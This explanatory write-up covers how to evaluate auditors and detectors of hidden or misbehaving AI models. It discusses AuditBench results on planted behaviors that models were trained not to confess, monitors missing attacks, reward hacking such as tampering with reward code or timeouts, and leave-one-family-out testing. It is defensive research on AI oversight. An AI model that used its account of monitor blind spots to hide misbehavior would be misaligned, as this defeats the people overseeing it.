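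An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. The table shows how tools that read or change activations affected the investigator's success rate, compared with chat alone.

| Behavior planted with | Confession prevented with | Average effect of activation tools |
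|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Imitation | About zero |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

A researcher would recommend these tools after testing only the models in the first row, but would advise against them after testing only those in the last row.

The most successful tool overall had the model continue many pieces of raw text outside the chat format. On models trained with documents and imitation, it raised the success rate from 40.2% to 86.6%, probably because the document-like text brought out behavior the models had learned from documents. On models trained with conversations and KTO, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse. Some of this difference may be because Sheshadri and colleagues refined the tools only on models trained by imitation.

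AuditBench varied how a behavior got into a model but compared tools only on models built from Llama-3.3-70B. It also released versions built from Qwen3-14B but didn't compare the tools on them, so its results can't show whether the same tools would work best on another model family.

The investigator's results also depended on which tools it used. One was a set of reports from Petri, an automated auditor that works from prepared scenarios, many of them about high-stakes sabotage. With these reports, the investigator detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but it detected a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. The overall success rates were fairly close, at 30.9% with Petri and 35.5% without it, so two searches can find similar numbers of failures but different kinds.

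The choice of test cases also matters for monitors. In *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that one monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers produced the test transcripts.

### What a pooled score can hide

Even a varied test set can mislead if people report only one overall score. Suppose a detector catches 95% of 800 cases from model A and 40% of 200 cases from model B. Its pooled catch rate is

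(0.95 × 800 + 0.40 × 200) / 1,000 = 84%

The detector misses most of B's misbehavior despite the respectable pooled figure. If the developer later replaced A with B, the catch rate would fall to 40% even with the same detector. The pooled figure also depends on how many cases the tester happened to collect from each model. With 500 from each, it would be 67.5%.

A pooled AUROC can be even more misleading. Suppose A misbehaves in 90 of 100 runs and B in 10 of 100. A detector gives every run by A a higher score than every run by B, but otherwise scores at random. Within each model, its AUROC is 0.5. Pooling the runs gives 100 bad and 100 harmless ones, or 10,000 pairs:

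| Bad run from | Harmless run from | Pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 8,100 | 8,100 |
| A | A | 900 | 450 |
| B | B | 900 | 450 |
| B | A | 100 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.90, even though the detector can't tell good behavior from bad in either model.

Pooling data sources can inflate a detector's AUROC, so Quan and colleagues also calculated AUROC separately for each source and averaged the results. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 0.962 on the pooled data and 0.943 on the per-source average. GPT-5 Nano's average (0.857) was higher than its pooled score (0.817), so pooling doesn't always raise a detector's score.

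Breaking scores down by type of misbehavior can reveal other weak spots. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was 99.7% accurate on cases where a model tampered with the code that computed its reward, but only 67.4% accurate on cases where a model interfered with the surrounding software, for example by changing a timeout. There were at most 43 cases of the second type, however.

### Leaving out one family at a time

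To estimate how a detector will do on an unfamiliar family, a developer can hide one family during development and use it only for testing. This is leave-one-family-out testing:

1. Group the models into families. Models with mixed ancestry belong to more than one group. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, for example, has a Qwen base and learned from DeepSeek's reasoning, so it should be absent whenever either family is left out.
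2. Collect both misbehavior and harmless runs from every family, on the same tasks where possible.
3. Remove one family completely. The developer must not use its runs to train the detector, write its prompt, choose a layer or set the threshold.
4. Build the detector and set its threshold on the remaining families.
5. Run it on the missing family and record its AUROC, catch rate and false positive rate.
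6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each of the other families.
7. Report the results for every family, and give the worst one as much prominence as the average.

It also helps to test a detector that did have the family in its training data, using separate runs for the test. The comparison can reveal why a detector does badly, as in this invented example with a threshold meant for 1% false alarms:

| Family | Caught when family is in training | Caught when family is left out | False positive rate when left out |
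|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 91% | 1% |
| B | 92% | 93% | 12% |
| C | 91% | 45% | 1% |
| D | 50% | 46% | 1% |

The detector catches an average of 69% of misbehavior in model families left out of its training, but results vary too much for that average to describe any of the four families. The detector transfers well to A. On B it needs a new threshold, which will probably lower its catch rate. It can easily detect C's misbehavior, but only if its training includes examples from C. It did badly on D even when trained on examples from D, so adding more of the same may not help much. The developer should instead try a different detector or give this one more information.

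Leaving out a family also shrinks the training set. In MALT, removing OpenAI's models would remove 46 of the 98 reward-hacking runs, so a detector might do worse because it had less data. A fair comparison would train another detector after removing 46 reward-hacking runs at random.

Differences in tasks can also look like differences between models. The monitors used by Khursheed and colleagues caught a smaller share of the rule-trained models' cheating overall, but on the 70 software tasks where every model cheated, they caught about the same share from each. A developer needs the overall rate to know how much cheating gets through, and the rate on shared tasks to know whether a model's cheating is harder to catch when the tasks are the same.

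The worst-family score is unreliable when each family has few test cases. If a detector truly catches 80% of cases in each of eight families, the lowest measured rate will average about 67% with 20 cases per family and about 76% with 200. Developers should report the uncertainty for each family and retest the worst one on fresh runs. MALT has only seven reward-hacking runs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so even a monitor that caught all seven could have a true catch rate as low as 65%.

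Because natural cases are slow to collect, developers may also need prompted or fine-tuned ones, but they should report those results separately.

A detector that passed on eight model families could still fail on as many as 31% of new ones, even if the new families were random draws from the same population. New models also differ systematically from old ones, for example in how long they can work alone. OpenAI's long-horizon model misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests had missed. If all the families in a test come from the same generation, leaving one out won't reproduce that kind of change.

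Splitting the data by release date comes closer to testing how a detector will perform on future models. A developer can build the detector using only data from models released before a certain date, test it on later ones, and repeat this for several dates to see how quickly the detector loses accuracy. The test still can't include misbehavior that no model has yet shown.
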